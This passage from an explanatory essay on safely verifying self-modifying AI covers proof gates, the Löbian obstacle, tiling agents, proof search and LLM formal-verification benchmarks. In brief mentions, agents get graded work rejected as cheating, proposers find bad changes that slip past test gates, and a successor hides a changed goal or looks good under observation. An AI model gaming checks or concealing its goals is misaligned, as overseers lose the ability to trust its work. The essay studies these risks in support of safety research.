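The theorems are about the worst case, and they don't show that the infinitely many missed improvements are common or large in practice. A reply in the forum discussion of *Design, Implement and Verify* gives the example of a program that is supposed to add two numbers, a and b. It first runs an unrelated program for a steps, and returns the wrong sum if that program halts within those steps. It therefore adds correctly for every input only if the unrelated program never halts, which may be impossible to prove. But someone building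 a calculator doesn't need to judge this program, because they can write one that just adds.

The same applies to self-modification. Rejecting the strange adder does not weaken the search if the proposer also suggests the ordinary one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from the theorems of Rice, Gödel and others that a system cannot maximize both its generality and the certifiability of its safety. That may be true of a gate that has to handle every possible program, but it does not show how much a system loses by proposing only changes it knows how to reason about.

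A rejected program doesn't always have a provable substitute. Suppose we list all the programs that a sound formal system can prove will answer every input with a number. We then define a new program that, on input n, runs the nth program on the list with input n and adds 1 to the result. The new program also answers every input, but it differs from the nth program on input n. No program that computes the same function can be on the list, so a gate using this formal system cannot prove that any version of the new program always answers. It is hard to think of a practical task that needs this function, though.

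Random programs give some evidence of how often hard cases arise by chance. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million of them, each 4 to 24 instructions long, and about 1.6% performed the forbidden operation. Tests that stopped after 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe programs, depending on program length, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none. In a separate run of 483,641 very short programs, his sound methods certified 98.2% for safety but only 42.6% for confidentiality, which means that a program's published output doesn't depend on a secret input. The 42.6% excludes programs whose true status he could not determine. He describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical".

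These programs are random strings of instructions for a toy machine, so the percentages are weak evidence about edits to a real AI system. A proposer that learns from the gate's verdicts also doesn't choose changes at random. With a test gate, it may find bad candidates that pass. A sound proof gate would reject them, and a proposer that aims to get its changes accepted has no reason to look for improvements that cannot be proved. So a proof gate probably gives up very little by rejecting the self-referential cases, and is likely to give up much more by rejecting ordinary changes whose benefits people can observe but not prove.

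### Schmidhuber's reply

Schmidhuber says the limits on provability "should not worry us", because humans cannot do much about an unprovable improvement either. This is reasonable as a claim about proof. If the axioms don't settle Goldbach's conjecture, a mathematician using the same axioms cannot settle it either. Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems, which assume a fully automated gate, do not cover one that consults a human. This is not evidence that the human would judge correctly.

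But people often make good decisions without settling the question. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard for ordinary computers, yet banks and websites have relied on encryption that would be easy to break if factoring were easy. They trust it because many capable people have looked for a fast factoring method and failed to find one. A gate that required a proof of security would have rejected this encryption, and we would have lost most of its benefits.

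Schmidhuber's axioms about probability can handle uncertainty about the environment. It is less clear how they would handle factoring or Goldbach's conjecture, because standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Checking another billion even numbers therefore cannot raise the conjecture's probability from 98% to 99%. A designer could add rules for treating unproved mathematics as uncertain, but the guarantee would then also depend on those rules.

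A test gate can act on such evidence without any of these axioms, although it will sometimes accept a bad change. Schmidhuber also co-wrote *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which describes a coding agent that uses benchmark results instead of proofs to guide changes to its own code.

Steunebrink's experience-based project tried to make mistakes less harmful. In the project summary that Kumar reproduces, the system makes small, reversible changes, phases them in if experience supports them and drops them if it does not. According to the summary, finding substantial changes with provable benefits takes either "tremendous foresight or intractable search". Small reversible steps would let a system use improvements it cannot prove, provided it notices a bad change while it can still undo it.

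## Proving that a successor can be trusted

A proof gate can reject a candidate that has the same axioms, goal and standard of proof as the incumbent if the candidate will itself act on proofs. To approve it, the incumbent has to show that whatever the candidate later proves safe will really be safe, and no consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic can show this about itself in general. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The obstacle can block a change as ordinary as a faster search for proofs, whereas the programs that defeat a gate in Moser and colleagues' theorems are contrived.

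### How the obstacle arises

Suppose the incumbent, A, runs a chemical plant. It carries out an action only after proving that the action is safe, and all its proofs use one formal system, or theory, called T. The candidate, B, follows the same rule and uses the same theory but searches for proofs ten times as fast. Installing B is also an action, so A needs a proof that it is safe. The obvious argument has three steps:

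1. B carries out an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore, every action that B carries out is safe.

A can establish the first step by reading B's code, and the third follows from the other two. The second step is that T is sound on questions of safety. People who trust T will readily accept this, but A has to prove it in T.

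Let P be the statement "action x is safe", and let □P stand for "T proves P". For every action x that B might take, A needs T to prove □P → P, which means that if T proves x is safe, then x is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it can also prove P. To complete the second step, A would therefore have to prove that every action open to B is safe, even unsafe ones such as venting toxic gas into the control room.

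The proof of Löb's theorem relies on three facts about T:

- If T proves P, then T also proves □P, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
- T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- T proves that if □P, then □□P.

It also needs a self-referential sentence L, which T proves to be equivalent to □L → P. In words, L is "if T proves this sentence, then P". Now suppose T proves □P → P. The argument goes like this:

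1. If □L, then □□L by the third fact. Since L is equivalent to □L → P, we also have □(□L → P), and the second fact then gives □P. So T proves □L → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P gives □L → P.
3. Line 2 is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. By the first fact, T also proves □L.
5. Lines 2 and 4 together give P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that T is consistent. If T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

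The problem also arises beyond arithmetic, in logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that many standard versions of these logics have rules like the three facts above and become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. It proposes two replacement logics that avoid this inconsistency.

A could skip the second step if it worked out exactly what B would do and proved each action safe. But A installs B to find proofs that A has not found, so A usually can't predict B's actions. Vingean reflection, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about whether a successor is reliable without knowing what it will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's principle that any realistic account of trust between agents has to allow for this unpredictability.

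### Agents that trust too little or too much

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies the problem for an agent with a default policy that supplies an action for every situation. A second component, which the agent does not fully trust, may suggest a different action. The agent takes the suggestion only if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. This requirement is weaker than the Gödel machine's, under which a change must be strictly better.

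Suppose an agent is considering whether to rewrite itself into a new agent of the same design, with a default policy at least as good as the old one. The new agent should do at least as well as the old default, because it departs from its own default only when it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. This reasoning assumes that whatever the agent's theory proves is true. If the theory is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent cannot prove that assumption, so it cannot approve the rewrite. If the designer adds an axiom stating that the theory is sound, the agent can approve the rewrite, but the theory becomes inconsistent, so the agent can also justify terrible decisions.

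Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the second case with an agent whose only goal is to press a button at some point, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will, so it concludes that waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so none ever presses the button.

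In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent must ensure that a button is eventually pressed. If it can prove that its next version will ensure this, it can leave the button to that version. Every later version can reason the same way, so the button is never pressed. An agent that uses ZFC presses the button immediately because it cannot prove that its next version is reliable. This limit on what it can prove prevents the mistake, so any way around the limit must also avoid the paradox.

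According to Fallenstein and Soares, the Gödel machine also faces the obstacle, and its demand for strict improvement causes a further difficulty. The machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, it could prove anything, and by luck it might prove and adopt the best possible policy. The machine therefore cannot rule out that staying as it is would turn out best. A proof has to exclude every possibility the axioms leave open, so it is hard to prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

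### Changing the theory from one version to the next

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses ZFC and cannot approve another successor in this way.

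A designer could start with a number too high for the machine to count down in its lifetime. This would remove most of the practical limit, but the designer would have to trust a stronger starting theory. A higher number would not help an agent approve an equal, and Fallenstein and Soares do not consider the countdown a satisfactory solution.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes two constructions from a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Both give an infinite sequence of agents in which each can prove that activating the next is justified, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. He considers the constructions clever but thinks they have a "nonstandard flavor", which is probably unavoidable unless one changes the problem.

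Weaver's own alternative is similar. All his agents reason in the same theory, but each has its own standard for acting, which depends on a constant (κ₁ for the first agent, κ₂ for the second and so on). Under the axioms, each constant is exactly one more than the next. Each agent's standard is therefore slightly stricter than its predecessor's, which lets the predecessor approve it.

No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these axioms, because counting down by one from any number eventually reaches zero. The axioms are still consistent if the underlying theory is, because each proof uses only finitely many of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. But the standards then have no definite content, so it is hard to know what an agent guarantees by meeting one.

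Another approach is to prove that the successor's theory is right only about statements of a certain form. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is right about every statement of the form "for every number k, some property holds of k", where a computer can check the property for any given k. One example is "for every k, the AI system has not destroyed the world by time k", provided the environment is computable. Each successor uses the next theory up the sequence, which has no end, so an agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites without giving its successors theories that are too weak to continue.

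This suits safety conditions well because most of them require that something never happens. A goal like pressing the button at some point requires instead that something eventually happens. Fallenstein and Soares show, however, that an agent can handle a goal of high total reward if later rewards count for less and the total stays finite. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) extends their result to environments that can be described by causal graphs with a particular structure. These results still require the agent to prove basic facts about its environment, and the constructions don't supply those proofs.

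### Successors that prove but do not act

Weaver also considers an easier case, in which an agent builds an assistant that only looks for proofs. Suppose the assistant uses the agent's own theory and reports that it has proved P. The agent now knows that P is provable, but Löb's theorem stops it from concluding that P is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. The agent can have the same problem with its own work if it has a short proof that P is provable, but the proof of P itself is too long to write out.

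A simple but incomplete remedy is to let a proof of "P is provable" permit whatever a proof of P would permit. This rule would not cover a case where the agent proved "either P is true or P is provable" without knowing which. It would also fail if the agent proved that every case of a general statement was provable but could not prove the general statement.

Weaver handles all these situations by adding the term "assertible" for statements that have a perfect justification. His axioms allow the step from P to "P is assertible" but not the reverse. The resulting theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and the designer's rule lets the agent act on "P is assertible" as it would on P. One drawback is that the theory can no longer assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. Another is that the agent's trust now comes from the designer's rule rather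 than from a proof in the theory.

A successor that acts is harder to approve because the agent must vouch in advance for every judgement the successor will make. One of Weaver's suggestions is to forbid the successor to act, or to limit which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

The theorem prover Milawa shows that a chain of successors can work well if they only prove things. Jared Davis developed it for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, which he completed in 2009. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe a small kernel to which Davis added a series of extensions. The kernel contains a simple proof checker that accepts only elementary steps, which makes proofs very long. Davis wrote a second checker that accepts larger steps, and used the first to verify a proof of this statement:

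If the second checker accepts a formula, then a proof of that formula exists that the first checker would accept.

The second checker could then verify a third, and so on, up to a program that searches for proofs itself. Checking the whole series took about 16 hours. Moore explains in *Milawa* that the final program does not have to write out the elementary proof of each formula it reports as proved. Davis proved that the elementary proof always exists, and the trusted checker verified his argument.

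This avoids the obstacle because the first checker only has to verify that it accepts every formula the second accepts, or □₂P → □₁P, where □₁ and □₂ stand for acceptance by the first and second checkers. It doesn't have to verify □₁P → P, which would affirm its own soundness. Each new checker saves a great deal of work, but the first could have accepted all the same formulas with unlimited time and memory. Its successors therefore cannot have stronger axioms, and if the kernel accepted a false statement, they might too.

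Showing that the kernel does not accept false statements required a different theorem prover, HOL4. Davis and Myreen used it to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel's 1,700 lines of code implement it correctly. They combined this with a verification of the software that runs the code, down to the machine instructions. Their final theorem is that when Milawa runs on this software, every statement it reports as proved is true. Anyone who relies on the theorem still has to trust HOL4 and the processor.

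A self-modifying agent could use the same method to speed up its proof checker. The method would also let A approve B in the chemical plant, if the gate required only that B act on the same kind of proof as A. A could show this just by reading B's code, and the people who chose T would be responsible for T's soundness. But A would still not have proved that B's actions are safe, or that B would run the plant better.

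### Confidence in place of proof

Perhaps an agent doesn't need a proof that its successor is reliable, and a well-founded high probability would be enough. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Switching to probability does not remove every difficulty, however. In the same year, Christiano, Yudkowsky and others proposed a system that could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, but Fallenstein later found that it has the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

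Logical induction, a more developed approach that Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, allows for uncertainty about unproved mathematics, which standard probability theory does not. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it has more time to compute. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market. The main requirement is that no trader following a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

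Garrabrant and colleagues derive a form of self-trust from this requirement. If a logical inductor conditions on its later self assigning a statement a probability of at least 90%, then in the long run its present probability for the statement is also about 90% or more. This is much weaker than □P → P because further evidence can still overturn the later judgement.

But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent deciding on a particular rewrite today cannot tell from the theorem whether its confidence is reliable yet.

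*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a similar kind of trust for a program that estimates quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. The program might learn that an argument exists for a quantity being large, without seeing the argument. If it trusted itself, it would raise its estimate on that basis alone. Löb's theorem does not appear to rule this out, but nobody has shown that a good estimator with this property exists.

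Demski and colleagues use probabilities to study tiling. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them later. The agents they study follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. Their theorems give conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

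One condition for tiling is that the agent's separate decisions don't undermine each other. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it decides each press separately and expects its other press to be red, it will press red. It would then do better to rewrite itself to plan both presses together, so its original way of deciding would not tile.

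The most realistic of the theorems does not require the agent to predict its later actions, but its other conditions are strong. A modification can change only one decision. The agent must also value its own best future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare the second condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their results as sketches and hope to replace these conditions with something based on logical induction.

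Even with better conditions, theorems of this kind would explain why an agent keeps its present design, which is useful if the design includes safeguards. They would not show when it should accept an upgrade. Utility in this model depends only on what the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by reaching the same decisions with less computation. *Seeking Collaborators* still describes tiling as a fruitful requirement because it rules out most existing decision theories.

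### Does self-improvement need special machinery?

Christiano and Mihaly Barasz helped refine the original problem at a workshop in November 2012, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. But in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano doubts that the problem deserves much attention of its own.

Christiano asks us to imagine an agent that shares our values and estimates uncertain quantities as well as people do. The expected value of installing a particular successor is one such quantity, so the agent will not predictably overestimate or underestimate it. People have no axiom of self-trust either. They trust their own judgement as far as experience supports it, and he thinks an agent should treat its own conclusions like those of a wise colleague, as evidence that may be wrong. If human-level AI systems can reason this way, they can also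 work out for themselves how to build reliable successors.

Yudkowsky's argument for proof assumed a system that changes itself a great many times, an assumption Christiano also questions. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then its earlier design work is obsolete. He concludes that we should think about "tens" of changes instead of "billions". A system can save up small changes and install them together, and old versions can monitor new ones. The most worrying bug would leave the system behaving almost normally while it pursued a different goal and hid that it was doing so. Christiano expects accidents to produce this combination only rarely.

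Defenders of proof reply that ordinary reasoning cannot provide enough confidence over a long series of changes. They argue that a person whose brain ran on a computer and who wanted to make a billion edits to it would probably either end up with very different values or stop early, because they could not be sure enough about each edit without a formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares make a more modest case. They accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but consider it well suited to source code. They therefore expect a self-improving system to use some form of formal logic whenever it needs very high confidence in a formal property of its successor's code.

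The more changes a system makes to itself, the less risk it can accept from each one. To keep the total risk of a bad change below 1%, a system that makes 30 changes can allow each a failure probability of about 1 in 3,000. With a billion changes, it can allow only about 1 in 100 billion. Testing might be enough to show that a change meets the first limit for some kinds of failure, but it can't realistically show that a change meets the second.

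Christiano is probably right that an agent can do without an axiom stating that everything it proves is true. But his argument assumes the agent already estimates the value of its successors well. Estimating this is hardest when the successor is much more capable than the agent or has learned to look good under observation, and in those cases the agent may have little past experience to learn from.

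## Searching for proofs on a limited budget

Even with suitable axioms, a system has to find a proof before it can install a change. Proof search is itself a form of generate-and-test, in which something proposes proofs and a checker tests them. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) treats the checker of Lean, a widely used proof language, as a computable function v(c, x, y). The function returns 1 if y is a valid proof of the statement x in the context c, and 0 otherwise. The context holds the definitions and earlier theorems that the proof can use. In the paper's system, a language model proposes shorter or better organised versions of existing proofs, and Lean filters out the invalid ones.

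The proposer can therefore guess, since a bad guess only wastes time. The proposer can even change as it works. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its own methods of finding proofs while a fixed copy of Lean checks the proofs.

However, the proposer must not be able to alter the statement or add axioms. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which freezes the theorem's statement and everything before it, so a language model can write only the proof. A separate program then compiles the file and rejects any proof that is unfinished or uses an axiom outside an approved list. Such precautions are necessary in practice. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write and verify whole software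 projects. On 14% of the specifications that the strongest agent failed to prove, the grader rejected its work as cheating.

### Levin search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a general way to search for answers that are easy to check. It runs every possible program in parallel, checks whatever each one outputs and stops at the first correct answer. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains that a program p with a length of l(p) bits receives a fraction 2^−l(p) of the computing time. If p produces a correct answer, the whole search takes at most

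2^l(p) × (time for p to produce the answer + time to check it).

A ten-bit program receives 1/1,024 of the time, so the search takes up to 1,024 times as long as running that program alone and checking its answer.

The Gödel machine uses a version of this called bias-optimal proof search. The search runs proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A short program can write a long proof, for example by looping through a million cases and repeating an argument for each. The search can therefore find some long proofs much sooner than it would by listing all proofs in order of length.

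The designer gives each proof technique w a prior probability P(w). In phase i, the search runs each technique whose probability is at least 2^−i for up to 2^i × P(w) steps, then undoes that technique's changes to the working memory. The time limits double from one phase to the next. Schmidhuber calls a search bias-optimal if, with T steps in total, it is sure to find any solution that takes at most P × T steps to generate and test, where P is the solution's prior probability. This search is bias-optimal up to a constant factor.

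Suppose the only technique that can prove a certain change worthwhile is 40 bits long and takes a million steps. Under a uniform prior, which treats every bit as a coin flip, its probability is 2^−40. The search then costs about

10^6 × 2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 steps,

or about 35 years at a billion steps a second. (Working in phases can multiply this by up to four.) If the prior comes from experience with earlier proofs and gives the same technique a probability of 2^−10, the cost is about 10^6 × 2^10, or 10^9 steps. That takes one second. The proof is the same in both cases, and the checker is no less strict.

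A learned prior can also slow the search. If it gave this technique a probability of 2^−60, the search would take a million times as long as with the uniform prior. A designer can limit the slowdown by averaging the two priors. The technique then keeps at least half of its uniform probability, so the search takes at most about twice as long as with the uniform prior alone. Similarly, Schmidhuber suggests that a machine that has already proved a rewrite worthwhile should spend half its time on techniques that start with the most recent successful one and the other half on new techniques.

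Schmidhuber proves that if some technique can prove statements of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the search needs at most a constant times f(k). But the constant includes 1/P(w), where P(w) is the probability that the search assigns to w, the program for that technique. He says the constants in Levin search are typically far greater than 10^1000. A Gödel machine could reduce its constant by rewriting its own proof searcher, but it would have to use the slow searcher to prove that the first rewrite is worthwhile.

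### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search doesn't work well for finding a faster version of an existing program, because running a candidate on a few inputs can't show that it is right on all of them. Hutter's algorithm, which he first presented in 2001, searches for proofs instead. It takes a program p* that is correct but may be slow, together with an input x, and runs three processes at once:

- The first uses 10% of the time to go through all proofs. It looks for a proof that some program p always gives the same output as p* and takes at most t_p(x) steps.
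- The second uses another 10% to calculate the time bound t_p(x) for each program found so far.
- The third uses the remaining 80% to run the program with the lowest bound. It allows 1 step, then starts again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, and changes to a faster program if one has turned up.

For every program p that has such a proof, the algorithm returns the answer within

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p.

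The factor is 5 because the restarts can take up to four times the program's time bound, and this process has only four fifths of the computing time. The constants d_p and c_p don't depend on the input, so the last term matters less as inputs get larger.

Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and for other known methods the number of steps grows more slowly, as n^2.81. Nobody knows whether any method takes only about n² log n steps. If such a method exists and someone could prove that it works, Hutter's algorithm already takes at most five times as many steps on very large matrices.

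The drawback is the size of the constants. If the proof is L bits long, then

c_p = 40 × 2^(L+1) × O(L²),

where O(L²) is the time needed to check one proof, up to a constant factor. A proof of 1,000 bits is only about as long as this sentence, yet 40 × 2^1001 is already more than 8 × 10^302. The other constant, d_p, is 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)), where l(p) and l(t_p) are the lengths of the program and of its time bound. Hutter calls his bounds "tremendous", but notes that people have successfully used Levin search, which has a tremendous factor of its own, when they handled it with care.

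Hutter also argues that requiring a proof is often a weak restriction, because people who invent an algorithm for a well-specified problem usually prove that it works. Manuel Blum discovered that some problems have no fastest algorithm, because every algorithm for them can be improved. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by considering only programs that come with proofs. His result is good evidence that a proof requirement need not slow a program much in the limit, at least for changes that keep its output the same. On any real computer, though, searching blindly through proofs would take far more time than it saved.

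### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

The computation needed for a blind search grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so shorter proofs would make the search much faster. Gödel announced in 1936 that a stronger theory can provide them. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some statements have a proof of some length n in the stronger theory but no proof shorter than f(n) in the weaker one.

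For example, let T be a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let G be the sentence "T has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10^100 symbols". If T had such a proof, G would be false, and T could also prove that G is false through a calculation verifying that the proof exists. T would then be inconsistent, so G must be true.

T can prove G by checking that no string of fewer than 10^100 symbols is a proof of G. But since G is true, any proof of it in T must have at least 10^100 symbols. If we add the axiom "T is consistent", the argument in the previous paragraph becomes a proof of G that would fit in a book.

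A self-modifying system can't get this benefit by proving the new axiom first, because an axiom it could already prove would not make its theory stronger. Its designer would have to decide that the axiom is trustworthy, and a false axiom could lead the system to accept bad changes. The sentence G is also contrived, and the theorem does not show how much shorter proofs about ordinary programs would become.

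Lemmas, intermediate results that a prover establishes once and then reuses, can shorten proofs without any new axioms. In the median project that Ye and colleagues' agents fully verified, lemmas written by the agents made up more than 70% of the lines of proof. When the agents wrote both the code and the proofs, they proved 84% of the specifications that needed no lemmas, but only 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

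### When the budget runs out

If a proof search stops after 30 minutes without finding a proof, the change may be bad, it may be good but unprovable from the axioms, or it may be good and have a proof that the search would have found a minute later. We can't tell which from the failed search. Ganguly and colleagues treat an unresolved statement as giving "no signal". EasyProver also tries to prove the negation of each statement, which is a better way to find out that a statement is false.

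If we know how often the prover finds proofs for real improvements, a failed search can tell us how likely a candidate is to be one. Suppose half of all candidates are improvements. If the prover would find a proof for 90% of the improvements, a candidate without a proof has only a 9% chance of being an improvement. If it would find one for only 10%, the chance is still 47%. For example, a prover would rarely find a proof that a new testing tool helps a coding agent, so its failure to find one gives almost no reason to think the tool is useless.

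The system also has to choose between spending longer on each candidate and trying more of them. Suppose it has 1,000 hours, and one candidate in ten is a provable improvement. It finds the proof for 30% of these improvements if it allows 5 minutes, for 50% if it allows 30 minutes and for 70% if it allows 2 hours. To keep the calculation simple, assume that every candidate uses its full allowance. The system then accepts this many improvements:

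| Time allowed per proof | If a candidate takes 1 minute to generate | If a candidate takes 10 hours to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 300 | 3.0 |
| 30 minutes | 97 | 4.8 |
| 2 hours | 35 | 5.8 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. If candidates take little computation to produce, it is usually better to give up on a proof quickly and try another candidate, but if each one takes a lot, such as training a neural network, it makes sense to search longer. The table counts all improvements equally, but a five-minute limit would be a poor choice if the most valuable changes had the longest proofs. A system can give every candidate a short attempt first and then double the time limit for those still unproven, as in Levin search.

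Experiments give some idea of how quickly the returns diminish. Ye and colleagues' strongest agent fully verified 27 projects within 90 minutes each, 25 of them within 45 minutes. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) gave language models repeated attempts at programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and showed them the verifier's error messages after each attempt. Most of the gains came in the first five attempts when the program was already written and lacked only hints for the verifier, but the success rate kept rising with further attempts when the model also had to write the program.

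### What language models have changed

A language model works like a learned prior, because it is far more likely to generate some proofs than others. If it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of writing a valid proof, it needs 1,024 independent attempts on average. Feedback from the checker can reduce this number considerably.

Progress in mathematics has been fast. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Seed-Prover solved just over half of PutnamBench, a set of formalised problems from an undergraduate competition. By October 2026, EasyProver had solved 669 of the 672 problems, along with all six from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model with no extra training. An agent can pass lemmas or alternative approaches to other agents, which report only their findings, so their failed attempts don't fill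 up its memory. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

People choose competition problems because they have solutions. Candidate self-modifications aren't filtered this way, so a proof gate has to deal with many that have no proof.

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for code together with a proof that the code meets them, a task they call vericoding. For most tasks, the models had five attempts. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 27% in Lean. The best single model for each language reached 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively. Dafny and Verus have automatic solvers that do much of the proof once the program contains suitable hints, such as facts that remain true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, the model has to supply more of the proof itself.

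People had written some of the specifications for earlier benchmarks. Language models had produced others from documentation or Python problems, and had translated many between languages. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so some of the proofs established less than intended.

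Newer models on their own did only slightly better in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a rerun of 423 of the Lean tasks with the models' reasoning modes switched off. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, compared with 22.5% for GPT-5 in the original test. On VERINA, a set of 189 tasks included in both tests, GPT-5.4 solved 21.7%. Ganguly and colleagues report that EasyProver resolved all 189 by proof or refutation. The two results are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.4 had to write code and had only five attempts and no tools, while EasyProver worked on fixed statements with many agents. But they suggest that much of the recent progress comes from giving models tools, feedback and more computation.

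Scores have also risen on tasks closer to routine verification work. In DafnyBench, the AI system only has to restore missing hints in 782 existing programs that come with their specifications. The best score was 68% in June 2024. In 2025, the best single model in Bursuc and colleagues' tests scored 89%, and in 2026 AxDafny reached 92.7%. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports solving 100 tasks from part of VeriSoftBench, whose tasks come from open-source verification projects. Earlier systems had solved 94, 69 and 65. Under a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may use, the count was 96 with one model and 89 with another.

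### Programs that are harder to verify

Because EasyProver could already solve nearly all the problems in the existing benchmarks, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one. An AI agent wrote Rust programs for 2,356 programming problems, and a tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean. The researchers kept 2,045 that passed their tests and gave the same outputs in both languages. Another agent then wrote specifications for them. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000, or 52.7%, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Some of the others may have been false, because the agent deliberately wrote some false specifications.

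Proofs about these programs have to deal with details that a mathematician could ignore. For example, a Rust program stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a calculation can overflow, and the proof has to rule this out even if it never happens. The proof's guarantee applies only to the Lean translation. The evidence that the original Rust program behaves the same way comes from running both on test inputs.

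Larger projects are harder still. Vero contains 43 projects adapted from real software, with 2,705 specifications that people reviewed. The best agent proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects, and ten projects were not completed by any agent. The best agent often got stuck on a group of specifications that depended on the same missing facts about the project as a whole. A score of 87% can be misleading for a proof gate, because even if only one specification is unproved, the new code may violate it.

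In five cases, the agents made the proofs easier by replacing an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one. They then proved all 250 specifications, up from 201 with the original algorithms. The simpler code was correct but less efficient. The result supports the idea that a proof gate can work better if the system chooses changes it can reason about.

Breen and colleagues measured this loss of speed. AxDafny verified 127 programs for the easy and medium problems in their new benchmark. When they translated these programs into Python and ran them on the original competition tests, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time, 6 ran out of memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Some of the delay came from the translation into Python, and the specifications had not required the programs to be fast. A self-modifying system that proved only that its new code was correct could therefore become slower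 with every accepted change. To prevent this, the gate would have to measure running time or require a proof about it.

All of these results come from benchmarks. Verified software that people use, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel and the HACL* cryptographic library, existed before language models could write such proofs, and experts did most of the work. The recent scores make it plausible that AI systems could greatly reduce this work, but they don't measure how much work it takes to verify a large program and keep the proofs up to date as the program changes.

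### Proofs about neural network weights

Verifying a neural network is a different problem from verifying ordinary code, even though neural networks now write many of the proofs about such code. Programmers usually write each part of a program for a reason, and a proof can build on that structure. A network's behaviour depends on a huge number of weights set by training, and nobody can say what most of them are for.

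The most common kind of proof about a network concerns small changes to one input. For example, it might show that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% would never alter the label a network gives a particular photograph. Verifiers often do this by calculating the range of values each unit in the network can have. Suppose a unit outputs 2x − y, or zero if that is negative. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this calculation through the network and checks whether the correct label always has the highest score.

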